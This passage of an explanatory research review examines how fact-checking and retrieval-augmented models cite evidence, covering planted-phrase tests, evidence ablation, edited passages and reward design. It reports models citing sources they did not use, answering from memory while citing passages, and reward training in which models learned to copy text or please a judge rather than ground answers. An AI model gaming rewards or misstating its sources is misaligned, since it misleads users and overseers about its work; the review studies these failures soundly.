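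Together, the wrong and ambiguous items make up about 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this share to the full benchmarks, because they had first filtered out many unclear statements and balanced the labels.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong evidence

Even if a fact-checking benchmark's labels are correct, a model can get credit for a verdict that cites the wrong passage. Dey and Collomosse measure this with the "warranted supports proportion", the share of a model's "supported" verdicts for which an entailment model finds that the cited text implies the claim. They asked three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, for a verdict and a supporting quotation. Their accuracy score only distinguishes "supported" from all other verdicts. In 5PILS and DP, the evidence comes from several retrieved documents.

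| Dataset | Accuracy | Warranted supports |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 82–89% | 48–69% |
| SciFact | 68–76% | 30–48% |
| 5PILS | 72–76% | 35–50% |
| DP | 58–67% | 30–46% |

In one case from 5PILS, the verdict was correct but the quoted passage supported a different date.

The table overstates the problem, at least for FEVER and SciFact. For these two datasets, the models received only the one evidence sentence that human annotators had marked. Across both, 88% of the "supported" verdicts were for claims that the annotators had also labelled as supported, so by their standard the evidence did back those verdicts. The entailment model accepted only 58.5% of those verdicts. Some of its rejections may be correct, if a model quoted too little of the sentence, but most of the apparent gap on these datasets seems to be the entailment model's own error.

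5PILS and DP have no human-marked sentences to compare with. More of the gap there is probably real, because a model choosing among several documents has more chances to quote the wrong one, but its size is unknown. The measure is better for comparing systems than for estimating how many citations are bad. It also has to be read together with accuracy, since a model can raise its score on the measure by answering "supported" only in the easiest cases.

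### Support is a relation between two texts

Better judges and cleaner labels would make all these measurements more accurate, but the measurements would still only compare a statement with a passage. The judge's verdict would be the same whichever model or person wrote the statement. The verifier that relies on "did not" in the Magic Johnson claim therefore passes as long as it cites the right sentence. A post-rationalised answer can even get 100% precision and recall if the search for matching pages is good enough.

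## How can one tell whether a model used the source it cites?

To find out whether a model used a source, researchers have to change what the model receives and see whether its answer or citation changes. Only models that read the documents before writing and add the citations themselves need this test. If a system writes its answer first and then searches for pages to cite, those pages can't have contributed to the answer.

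A citation is faithful if the cited document both supports the statement and influenced it. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should write something else or get the statement from another document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. The first condition is hard to test from outside, because a model that falls back on its memory may write exactly what it wrote before. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested the second.

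Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered questions that people had typed into Google, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and ran the model again. The added phrase doesn't support the answer, so they counted a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

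| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

In 57% of cases, one model cited a document that Wallat and colleagues had altered to attract a citation. The paper's summary overstates this result by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because the experiment did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The paper's percentages also leave out runs in which the original phrase did not reappear, about a third of the total. The researchers did not measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted phrase.

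### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan added this control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using the much smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program picks the four consecutive words of a sentence that have the most characters in total, and adds them to the end of a passage which that sentence did not cite.
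3. The model answers again. The program finds the sentence most similar to the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article about him, which mentions the role. The program then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among the five passages.

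Khan and Bhuyan measure how much of this the planted words caused:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

When the four words go into a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite, the second term is always zero. Taking the words out restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picks its most likely next word. The program chose the passage because that answer did not cite it for this sentence. On Natural Questions (NQ), the citation moved for 52 of 371 claims, so the attributable rate is 14.0%.

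When the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because the program selected these passages for being cited. With the words planted, the model cited 79% to 90% of them, depending on the dataset, so the attributable rate is negative, between −10 and −21 points. A rate that starts at 100% can only fall, so this result doesn't show that planting makes citations better. Counting only citations attached to the original claim gives 10.6% to 19.7%, but three of the four datasets have too few questions for a reliable estimate.

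Khan and Bhuyan also replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. They had to measure the control for this test. Without planted words, the models cited the replacement passage for only 17 of 7,625 claims.

Wallat and colleagues found 57% and Khan and Bhuyan only 14%, perhaps because the studies allowed different numbers of citations. In Wallat and colleagues' study, Command R+ could attach several documents to one phrase, so it could cite the altered document in addition to the right one. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. The control probably doesn't explain the gap, because both studies added the words to uncited passages, where the control should be about zero.

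### Does training for correct answers help?

Three open search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, started from the same Qwen model. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly for correct final answers. The table gives attributable rates for words planted in uncited passages. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
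|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

R-Search's three-point increase on RAGTruth is the only statistically significant difference from the base model. The agents' rewards don't depend on which passage they cite, so it isn't surprising that their citations didn't improve.

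But the test could have missed a useful improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. The base model's highest rate is 14.8%, so an agent would have had to cut that rate roughly in half to have that chance of being detected. The agents also worked in an unfamiliar setting, with five fixed passages and no searching. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, and we don't know how it would have cited passages for those questions. Without a model trained on the same data by other means, we can't attribute R-Search's increase to reinforcement learning.

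### What does a moved citation show?

Khan and Bhuyan conclude from the Ledger example that the model cited a source it had not used. That is surely true of the second citation, because the cartoon summary did not contain the answer until they added it. But the answer need not have come from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in his article both times, then chosen a citation by looking for a passage with similar words. A model could also pass the test without using any of its sources, if it remembered that Ledger played the Joker, cited his article because it matches, and kept citing it whatever anyone added to the other passages.

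The altered passage, which is about the Joker, also supports the answer a little better than before because it now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". The model was instructed to use only the numbered passages, so citing one that contains those words could count as following instructions, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. They have not checked by hand how many cases fit this explanation. I would still call the cartoon passage a bad citation, since the Ledger article was available and supports the whole claim.

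So the test shows that wording can pull a citation away from a better source.

### Changing the fact

A more direct test for memory is to change the fact in the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value found in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. A model that then gives the false value followed the passages, while one that repeats the original must have used its memory, because the passages no longer contain that value.

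Qwen2.5-7B answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages that had been edited to give the date as 1866. But it repeated the false date when edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967.

On ASQA, a set of factual questions, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. The share was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For the four largest models tested, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

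These rates depend a good deal on how the passages are edited. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unedited, so a model could read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they also edited the titles and dropped cases where the question contained the value, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

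The test shows whether a model follows the passages or its memory when the two disagree, but not which one it used for its original answer, when they agreed. The model may have first taken 1037 from the passages and used its memory only when they gave the absurd 1866 instead. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the false value from the passages, added the one it remembered and warned that the source looked wrong.

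Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary support check could detect answers given from memory. The four entailment models they tried did no better than chance. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, so the check is bound to pass. This explanation applies to unedited passages, where the document and the model's memory give the same year, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages did not agree with the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory had a cited passage containing the value it gave. A checker that compared the years would have caught them, so the experiment mostly shows that these entailment models are bad at comparing numbers.

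### Removing the source

Researchers can also remove a source and see what changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes one document at a time and records whether the answer or the citations change, separately from whether they are correct. *SelfCite* (2025) works with probabilities and uses them as a reward in training. Let r be a statement, C all the text the model received and E the sentences it cites. The reward adds two scores:

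- Necessity is log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E), the drop in the statement's probability when the cited sentences are removed.
- Sufficiency is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), the change when only the cited sentences remain.

The log p(r | C) terms cancel, leaving log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E). Suppose a model gives an obscure fact a probability of 0.7 with only the cited sentences and 0.1 without them. The reward is log(0.7/0.1), or 1.95 with natural logarithms. For "Berlin is the capital of Germany", the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97, giving a reward of only 0.02. The reward would be that low even if the model had taken the answer from the document, because the model could also have answered without it.

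This limits how well such scores can detect answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues compared several detectors by how often each ranked an answer from memory as more suspicious than an answer from the passages. Guessing would get 50%. Their version of the necessity score got between 52% and 69%, depending on the model. The best detector, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, averaged 79%. Even so, at most 45% of the answers it flagged had come from memory.

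The detector measures what a model can answer from memory rather than what it relied on for its answer. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value for 220 claims, but when given edited passages, it followed them for 191 of those claims.

### Inside the model

One can also examine the model's internal computation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other. After each change, they measured whether the model had become more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence without one.

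In one example, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for the capital of Uganda. The network's early layers process "Uganda" in the document and pass information to the same word in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other was enough to switch the citation on or off. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that whether the model cites depends partly on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

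Researchers could also change the citations while leaving the answers nearly unchanged. Making the relevant parts of the network 20% stronger restored more than 90% of the missing citations. Weakening some of those parts removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations.

If other models work similarly, this could explain the Heath Ledger case. The name would lead the model to cite the cartoon wherever the answer came from. But van Dort and Heuss studied one model with one document at a time, and they did not trace how it produces the answer, so they can't say how far the processes behind the answer and the citation overlap. Their design also makes name-matching look shallower than it may be. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so checking whether a document mentions Uganda was a good way to decide whether to cite it. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its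 capital.

### Rewarding grounded reasoning

Since rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to improve citations, several groups have rewarded grounding directly. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether the reasoning that search agents write after each search made proper use of the text they had found. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents, Search-R1's reasoning met this standard only 56% of the time. They then trained a similar agent with a small extra reward for grounded reasoning. Averaged over seven datasets, the share of grounded reasoning rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%.

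The timing of the reward mattered. When Xu and colleagues applied it from the start instead of after the first pass through the training data, grounding reached 76.6% but only 43.3% of the answers were correct. They think the early reward kept the agent from exploring other ways to solve the questions. The same small judge model supplied both the reward and the final grounding scores, so the agent may partly have learned to get high scores from that judge.

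*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* trains a model with rewards for answering correctly, citing the right documents and following a fixed format, plus a reward from a judge that scores the reasoning. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several documents, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of its reasoning judged faithful from 58.5% to 83.9%. Without the judge's reward, the figures were still 51.5% and 82.0%, so most of the gain came from the simpler rewards. The paper notes that its measure describes the written reasoning, which may not match the model's computation.

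Accuracy scores can miss the effects of rewarding a model for faithfulness. When *MedAgent-R1* (2026) removed all the faithfulness rewards from its medical system, accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 74.8%, but the fabrication rate rose from 4.7% to 28.5%. *DR Tulu* (2025) switched off the citation reward partway through training a research agent, and the agent's average score rose slightly, from 60.6 to 61.2. The agent had already trained with that reward for 650 steps, so the result doesn't show that the reward was useless from the start.

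Rewarding a model for supported statements can also teach it to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the proportion of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. The score for including the correct short answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When a penalty for copying was added, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

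Pham and colleagues got better results by scoring each sentence separately and rewarding it only if it was not copied, said more than the question and had support in the passages. Across four models and five datasets, this typically cut the error rate of sentences the models had not copied by 38%, and it produced 46% more such sentences with support. However, a model can still earn the reward by writing a sentence from memory that the passages happen to confirm.

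A training reward can test whether a model relies on its evidence only if it involves changing that evidence. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running their planting test during training and penalising the model when its citation moves. This might make citations more stable, but the model could learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage and still answer from memory.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rewarding reliance. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it will use. The training program then makes the cited evidence worse and measures the probability of "helpful" again. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent receives a reward of 0.6, and if it stays at 0.9, the agent receives nothing. This reward depends on how the agent rates the evidence, so an agent could learn to call bad evidence unhelpful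 and still answer from memory. Ma and colleagues add a separate reward for agreement between the final answer and the evidence, but an agent answering from memory can also receive that reward whenever its answer matches the documents.

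## Does the verdict change when the evidence changes?

Researchers can run the same kind of test on verifiers. Because a verifier gives one of a few labels, researchers can often predict how its verdict should change when the evidence changes.

### Two claims, two passages, four pairs

Schuster and colleagues wrote the fictional passage about Magic Johnson and the Giants for a test set of this kind. They started from a FEVER claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and passage that contradict the first two. Combining each claim with each passage gives four pairs.

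| Claim | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | refuted (the FEVER pair) | supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | supported | refuted |

Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted. A model given only the claim has to answer the same way both times, so it gets two of the four pairs right. A model given only the passage also gets two right. Background knowledge about basketball doesn't help either, because a model that always labels the second claim supported and the first refuted is still right on only two pairs.

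This "symmetric" test set has 956 pairs, built from 239 FEVER pairs. It leaves out the "not enough information" label. Two people labelled 285 randomly chosen pairs and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time (kappa 0.88). They found typos or small grammatical errors in 2% of the pairs.

Schuster and colleagues then tested three models trained on FEVER. NSMN was the leading system in a FEVER competition, and ESIM is an older neural network for comparing two sentences. The scores are percent accuracy on supported and refuted claims.

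| Model | FEVER development set | Newly written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

All three models lost more than 20 points, and BERT also lost its lead.

Schuster and colleagues chose 239 original pairs that NSMN had judged correctly, so that they could measure the drop on the new pairs. NSMN's score of 58.7% appears to cover only the three new pairs in each group of four. If NSMN had relied entirely on the claim, it would have got the original claim wrong with the new passage, and the second claim right with only one of the two passages. It would therefore have scored 33% on the new pairs, not 50%. NSMN scored well above 33%, so it used the passage fairly often. With the original pairs included, it would have scored about 69%.

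Some of the drop may also come from how the invented passages are written. One says that Aristotle "missed the opportunity to join Plato's Academy in Athens and never visited the place", which is not how Wikipedia usually puts things. Not every model trained only on FEVER scores below 60% on the symmetric set. In their 2021 paper on VitaminC, Schuster and colleagues report a score of 87.1% for a newer model, ALBERT-xlarge.

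A high score can also mislead, because some groups are easy to solve by matching words. In one, the claims are that Tim Roth is an English actor and that he is an American actor, and one passage describes him as English and the other as American. A verifier could get all four pairs right by checking whether the claim's nationality appears in the passage. It would be relying on its evidence, but it would fail on any claim that takes more than word matching. Using a language model to write the pairs, as in the GPT-4 version of the test described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), makes the set easier to extend but doesn't remove this weakness.

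### Edits that Wikipedia's own editors made

VitaminC takes most of its passages from real Wikipedia edits instead of inventing them. Schuster and colleagues collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick out some 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed a factual change in 107,056 of them. Where possible, 70 English speakers then wrote two claims for each edit, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports.

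For example, an editor updated the figure in a sentence about worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that Toyota has sold more than 5 million of them, and the new one supports it. Neither sentence contains the number 5 million. Annotators were told to avoid copying exact values, because otherwise the supporting sentence would usually share more words with the claim than the refuting one would.

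This produced 325,724 claim-sentence pairs. Another 163,180 pairs came from FEVER claims with invented edits, made in the same way as the symmetric set.

In 2021, a small ALBERT model trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56% of FEVER claims when it received a contrasting passage. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86%, while lowering its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims only slightly, from 95.1% to 94.2%.

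Current models do much better without special training. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, took the real VitaminC edits that change a number and found 5,227 cases where the old and new sentences require opposite verdicts on the same claim. They counted a case as correct only if the model judged the claim correctly with both sentences. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, got 84.3% of cases right. Some of its failures were answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. It judged 91.0% of the individual claim-sentence pairs correctly, or 96.7% excluding the unreadable answers.

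### Sensitive to the evidence, but wrong about it

Aarnes and Setty also trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on claims with altered numbers. They took real claims from the QuanTemp dataset and made false versions by changing the figure but keeping the evidence the same. For example, they took a claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020 and replaced the figure with "six percent". After training, the model correctly judged 97.5% of QuanTemp's original and altered test claims.

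On the VitaminC cases, however, the trained model got both sentences right only 54.5% of the time, about 30 points below the untrained model. It took $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether the two numbers are close, which works when false claims contain a clearly different number, but not when the claim sets a limit and the true figure falls just short of it. Consistent with this, it wrongly accepted a claim in 31.5% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 15.0%, while the untrained model made the two mistakes about equally often.

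This model's verdicts depend on the numbers in the evidence, so it would pass many tests that replace one number with a very different one. A changed verdict shows that a model is sensitive to the evidence, but the model may still be applying a bad rule.

One partial remedy is to include edits that should make no difference. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tests a search agent with both kinds of edit. The agent responded correctly in 92.2% of cases when an edit only paraphrased the evidence. When an edit changed the meaning, so that the agent should have changed its answer or declined to give one, the average was 69.4%. Using both tests exposes models that react to any change in wording as well as models that ignore their evidence. Passing both still doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one case, not all six sensors had passed a check according to the evidence,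 and the model wrongly concluded that some had, when all six may have failed.

### Taking the evidence away

Instead of replacing the evidence, one can remove it. A verifier that depends on its evidence should then answer "not enough information". Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, built a test on this idea, which they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

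1. The verifier receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
2. A program deletes the cited sentences.
3. The verifier judges the claim again from the remaining sentences and cites new ones, which the program also deletes.
4. This continues for a fixed number of rounds, four in the published experiments.

In one example, the first sentence of a document supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Without that sentence, a verifier should stop answering "supported" unless another sentence establishes the claim. Deng and colleagues found that verifiers often keep their verdict and cite an irrelevant sentence, or none at all.

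All the claims in the test are ones that annotators marked as supported or refuted. Accuracy always means agreement with that original label, even after the evidence has gone, so a good verifier's accuracy should fall to zero. If a₀ is the accuracy before any removal, a₁ the accuracy after the first round and a_R the accuracy after the last of R rounds, the three measures are:

- Immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀
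- End-state retention = 1 − a_R/a₀
- Ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R)/R

Suppose a verifier starts with an accuracy of 0.80, and three rounds of removal reduce it to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.36. Its immediate sensitivity is 1 − 0.50/0.80, or 0.375. Its end-state retention is 1 − 0.36/0.80, or 0.55. The average accuracy over the three rounds is 0.42, so the ideal offset is 0.58.

A perfect verifier would score 1 on all three measures, but two of the names are confusing. A high "retention" is good because the formula subtracts the retained accuracy from 1. A high "offset" is also good, although it sounds like a distance from the ideal.

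Ideal offset also doesn't account for starting accuracy, so a verifier can score better by being wrong more often at the start. If every accuracy in the example is halved, to 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18, the ideal offset rises from 0.58 to 0.79, while immediate sensitivity and end-state retention stay the same.

The following results are in percent. Check-COVID contains claims about COVID-19 to check against scientific sources.

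| Dataset | Verifier | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| FEVER | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| SciFact | GPT-4o-mini | 83.4 | 62.8 | 99.1 | 87.1 |
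| SciFact | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.4 | 76.3 | 97.8 | 92.1 |
| SciFact | Qwen2.5-32B | 76.3 | 73.6 | 99.8 | 92.3 |
| SciFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| ClimateFEVER | GPT-4o-mini | 65.5 | 75.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 |
| ClimateFEVER | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 73.7 | 96.8 | 94.1 |
| ClimateFEVER | Qwen2.5-32B | 51.7 | 79.7 | 100 | 96.1 |
| ClimateFEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4 | 37.1 | 72.9 | 70.9 |
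| Check-COVID | GPT-4o-mini | 88.6 | 66.3 | 97.4 | 86.3 |
| Check-COVID | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 70.9 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| Check-COVID | Qwen2.5-32B | 83.7 | 68.9 | 99.7 | 89.2 |
| Check-COVID | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 44.7 | 92.8 | 74.3 |

Llama responded least. On FEVER, it kept 56% of its starting accuracy after the first removal and 32% after four rounds. GPT-4o-mini also kept more than a fifth of its FEVER accuracy to the end. On the other three datasets, final accuracy was mostly close to zero; the main exception was Llama on ClimateFEVER.

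In 12 of the 16 rows of Deng and colleagues' results, the verifier lost more than half of its accuracy when the sentences it had cited were removed. The four exceptions are all Llama. These results don't support their general conclusion that current verifiers rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. There is strong evidence of a problem only for some models, and mainly on FEVER, whose claims about popular Wikipedia topics are the easiest to judge from memory. They also propose REAL, a training method that teaches a verifier to abstain when its evidence is missing.

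### What is left after the removal

A verifier that keeps its verdict may still have evidence, because the program deletes only what the verifier cited, and verifiers don't cite everything relevant. On FEVER, the four models' initial citations covered between 65% and 70% of the gold evidence, so about a third of it remained in the next round. On ClimateFEVER, Gemini's citations covered only 38%. Evidence may remain even after all of FEVER's gold evidence is deleted, because the annotators marked only enough sentences to justify a verdict. For example, an article about a British band may well mention its nationality more than once.

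A low immediate sensitivity can therefore come from poor citing rather than reliance on memory, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the removal helps because if the verifier next cites a second good sentence, the program deletes that one too. But if the verifier cites an irrelevant sentence, the program deletes that sentence and leaves the good one. Deng and colleagues stopped after four rounds partly because verifiers then often cite sentence numbers that don't exist, which leaves nothing to delete.

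They looked for further signs of memory inside Llama by comparing its internal state in each round with its state when it received only the claim. As the evidence disappeared, the internal state moved closer to the claim-only state on three of the four datasets. This is weak support, because a document without its useful sentences is more like having no document, so the state might move that way even in a verifier that was about to abstain.

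Giving the verifier passages about something else is a cleaner way to remove all the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) did this for 300 AVeriTeC claims, using questions and answers that annotators had written for other claims. It tested four open models and a procedure in which several model calls debate and audit the evidence. Each system still gave a definite verdict on between 7% and 14% of the claims. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Deng and colleagues, who used other claims and older models and measured accuracy relative to its starting value. But they suggest that leftover evidence could explain a good part of the verdicts that remained after the first removal.

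Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat the remaining 7% to 14% as clear errors, because a model can be right from memory. Whether it should answer from memory depends on what the system is for. But even a correct verdict suggests that the verifier isn't relying on the passages, since nothing in them could have justified it.

Abstaining is also weak evidence of careful reading if a verifier abstains too easily. With the annotated evidence in place, Pavlíček and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 of the 300 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger models declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. A removal test could make such a model look good, because it often answers "not enough information" even when the evidence is present. This may have happened with Qwen2.5-32B on ClimateFEVER, where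 it had the best removal scores of the four models but judged only 51.7% of the claims correctly with all the evidence available.

Deleting an equal number of uncited sentences would be a useful control. If the verifier abstains just as often, the shorter document is causing the abstentions, not the loss of cited evidence.

Deleting whole sentences is also a coarse test, because evidence is often insufficient for lack of a single detail. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed smaller parts while keeping the text fluent, and asked people whether the missing part mattered for the verdict. This deals with the problem of leftover evidence, since a person has confirmed that the remaining text is insufficient. The three models they tested recognised the gap in 63% of cases when a date was missing, but in only 21% when an adverbial modifier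 was missing (a word or phrase such as "temporarily" that qualifies the rest of the sentence). The models are old, but the difference shows how much the result of a removal test can depend on what researchers remove.

### Can one trust the edited text?

Editing evidence can go wrong in more ways than deleting it. The edit may not change the correct verdict, or it may make the passage contradict itself. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) describes an attempt to change one fact in the evidence for 7,276 questions that need several documents. An edit passed the automatic checks for only 5,169 of them (71%).

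In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), which studies how models weigh evidence against what they already believe, three annotators checked each of 100 passages edited with GPT-4o's help. By majority vote, 92% were plausible and free of obvious traces of editing, and 88% matched the intended label. A verifier that read every passage perfectly would therefore score only about 88% on such a set.

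Editing can also make claims unnatural. One of Aarnes and Setty's edits replaces the number in a true claim with a row of "#" signs and labels the result "false". Nobody can tell what such a claim says, so it isn't false, but the models could only answer "true" or "false". GPT-5.4 Pro gave the expected answer for 17% of these claims and averaged 74.0% over all six kinds of altered true claims. Leaving out the "#" claims would raise that average to roughly 87%, so much of the apparent weakness comes from one odd kind of edit. Real revisions like those in VitaminC avoid this problem, but they cover a narrower range of facts, and about 47% of them change a number.

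Sometimes the verdict should stay the same when the evidence changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests whether language models' legal verdicts depend on the law they name by asking about a different law and checking whether the verdict changes. Two laws can lead to the same outcome in one case, so an unchanged verdict may be correct. The paper therefore gives most weight to cases where the correct verdict differs between the two laws. Fact-checking tests have the same problem whenever researchers replace a piece of evidence without working out what the new verdict should be.

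### Claims that are wrong in a minor part

In most of these tests, the edit changes the main point of the claim or its evidence, so a verifier that checks only the main point could pass them all. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, wrote claims to catch this shortcut. The evidence supports the most prominent part of each claim but contradicts a less prominent part. They call such claims compositionally infeasible.

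In one example, a breast cancer trial accepts only Japanese women who have a HER2-positive tumour larger than 2 cm and have not had treatment before. The false claim is that women with HER2-positive tumours over 2 cm can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A verifier that checks only the cancer type and tumour size will find both in the criteria and may accept the claim.

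Liu and colleagues started from true claims in three scientific datasets, which use clinical trial reports, tables and charts as evidence. For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed the underlying facts and the conclusions that follow from them, changed one conclusion but none of the facts, and wrote a false claim based on the changed conclusion. After a manual check, 583 of these claims remained. The next table compares how often eight models accepted them with how often they accepted the datasets' own true and false claims, in percentages averaged over the three datasets.

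| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims accepted | Claims with a false minor part accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.8 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.8 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.4 | 10.8 | 19.8 |
| o4-mini | 83.0 | 11.0 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 82.9 | 12.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5 | 24.9 | 36.3 |

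Every model accepted more of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones, on every dataset. The gap ranged from 2.0 points for GPT-5.4 on tables to 26.7 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. The models that accepted the fewest new false claims also tended to accept fewer true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected almost a third of the true claims, so its low acceptance of false claims is partly due to a general tendency to reject claims.

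Stricter instructions had a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part, it rejected more of the new false claims but also more true ones. Asking it to list the parts first made it reject even more of both. They conclude that instructions change how willing a model is to accept a claim, not how well it tells true claims from false ones.

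They also tested whether the models had overlooked the relevant facts or failed to combine them. Giving the models a list of those facts did not consistently help. Adding sentences that explained how the facts fit together did, which suggests that combining them was harder. But the breast cancer claim needs little combining, since the criterion that only Japanese women can enrol contradicts it directly. A model that accepts that claim may have stopped checking too early.

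Some of the accepted claims may not be clearly false, because the researcher who checked all of GPT-5-mini's claims worked alone and could see which conclusion it had altered. Knowing where a mistake is makes it more obvious. The researcher kept 84% to 87% of the claims in each dataset, and most of those discarded were ambiguous. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since rewriting 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in a longer, more formal style made little difference to the models' accuracy.

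## What should a fact-checker do when its evidence and its memory disagree?

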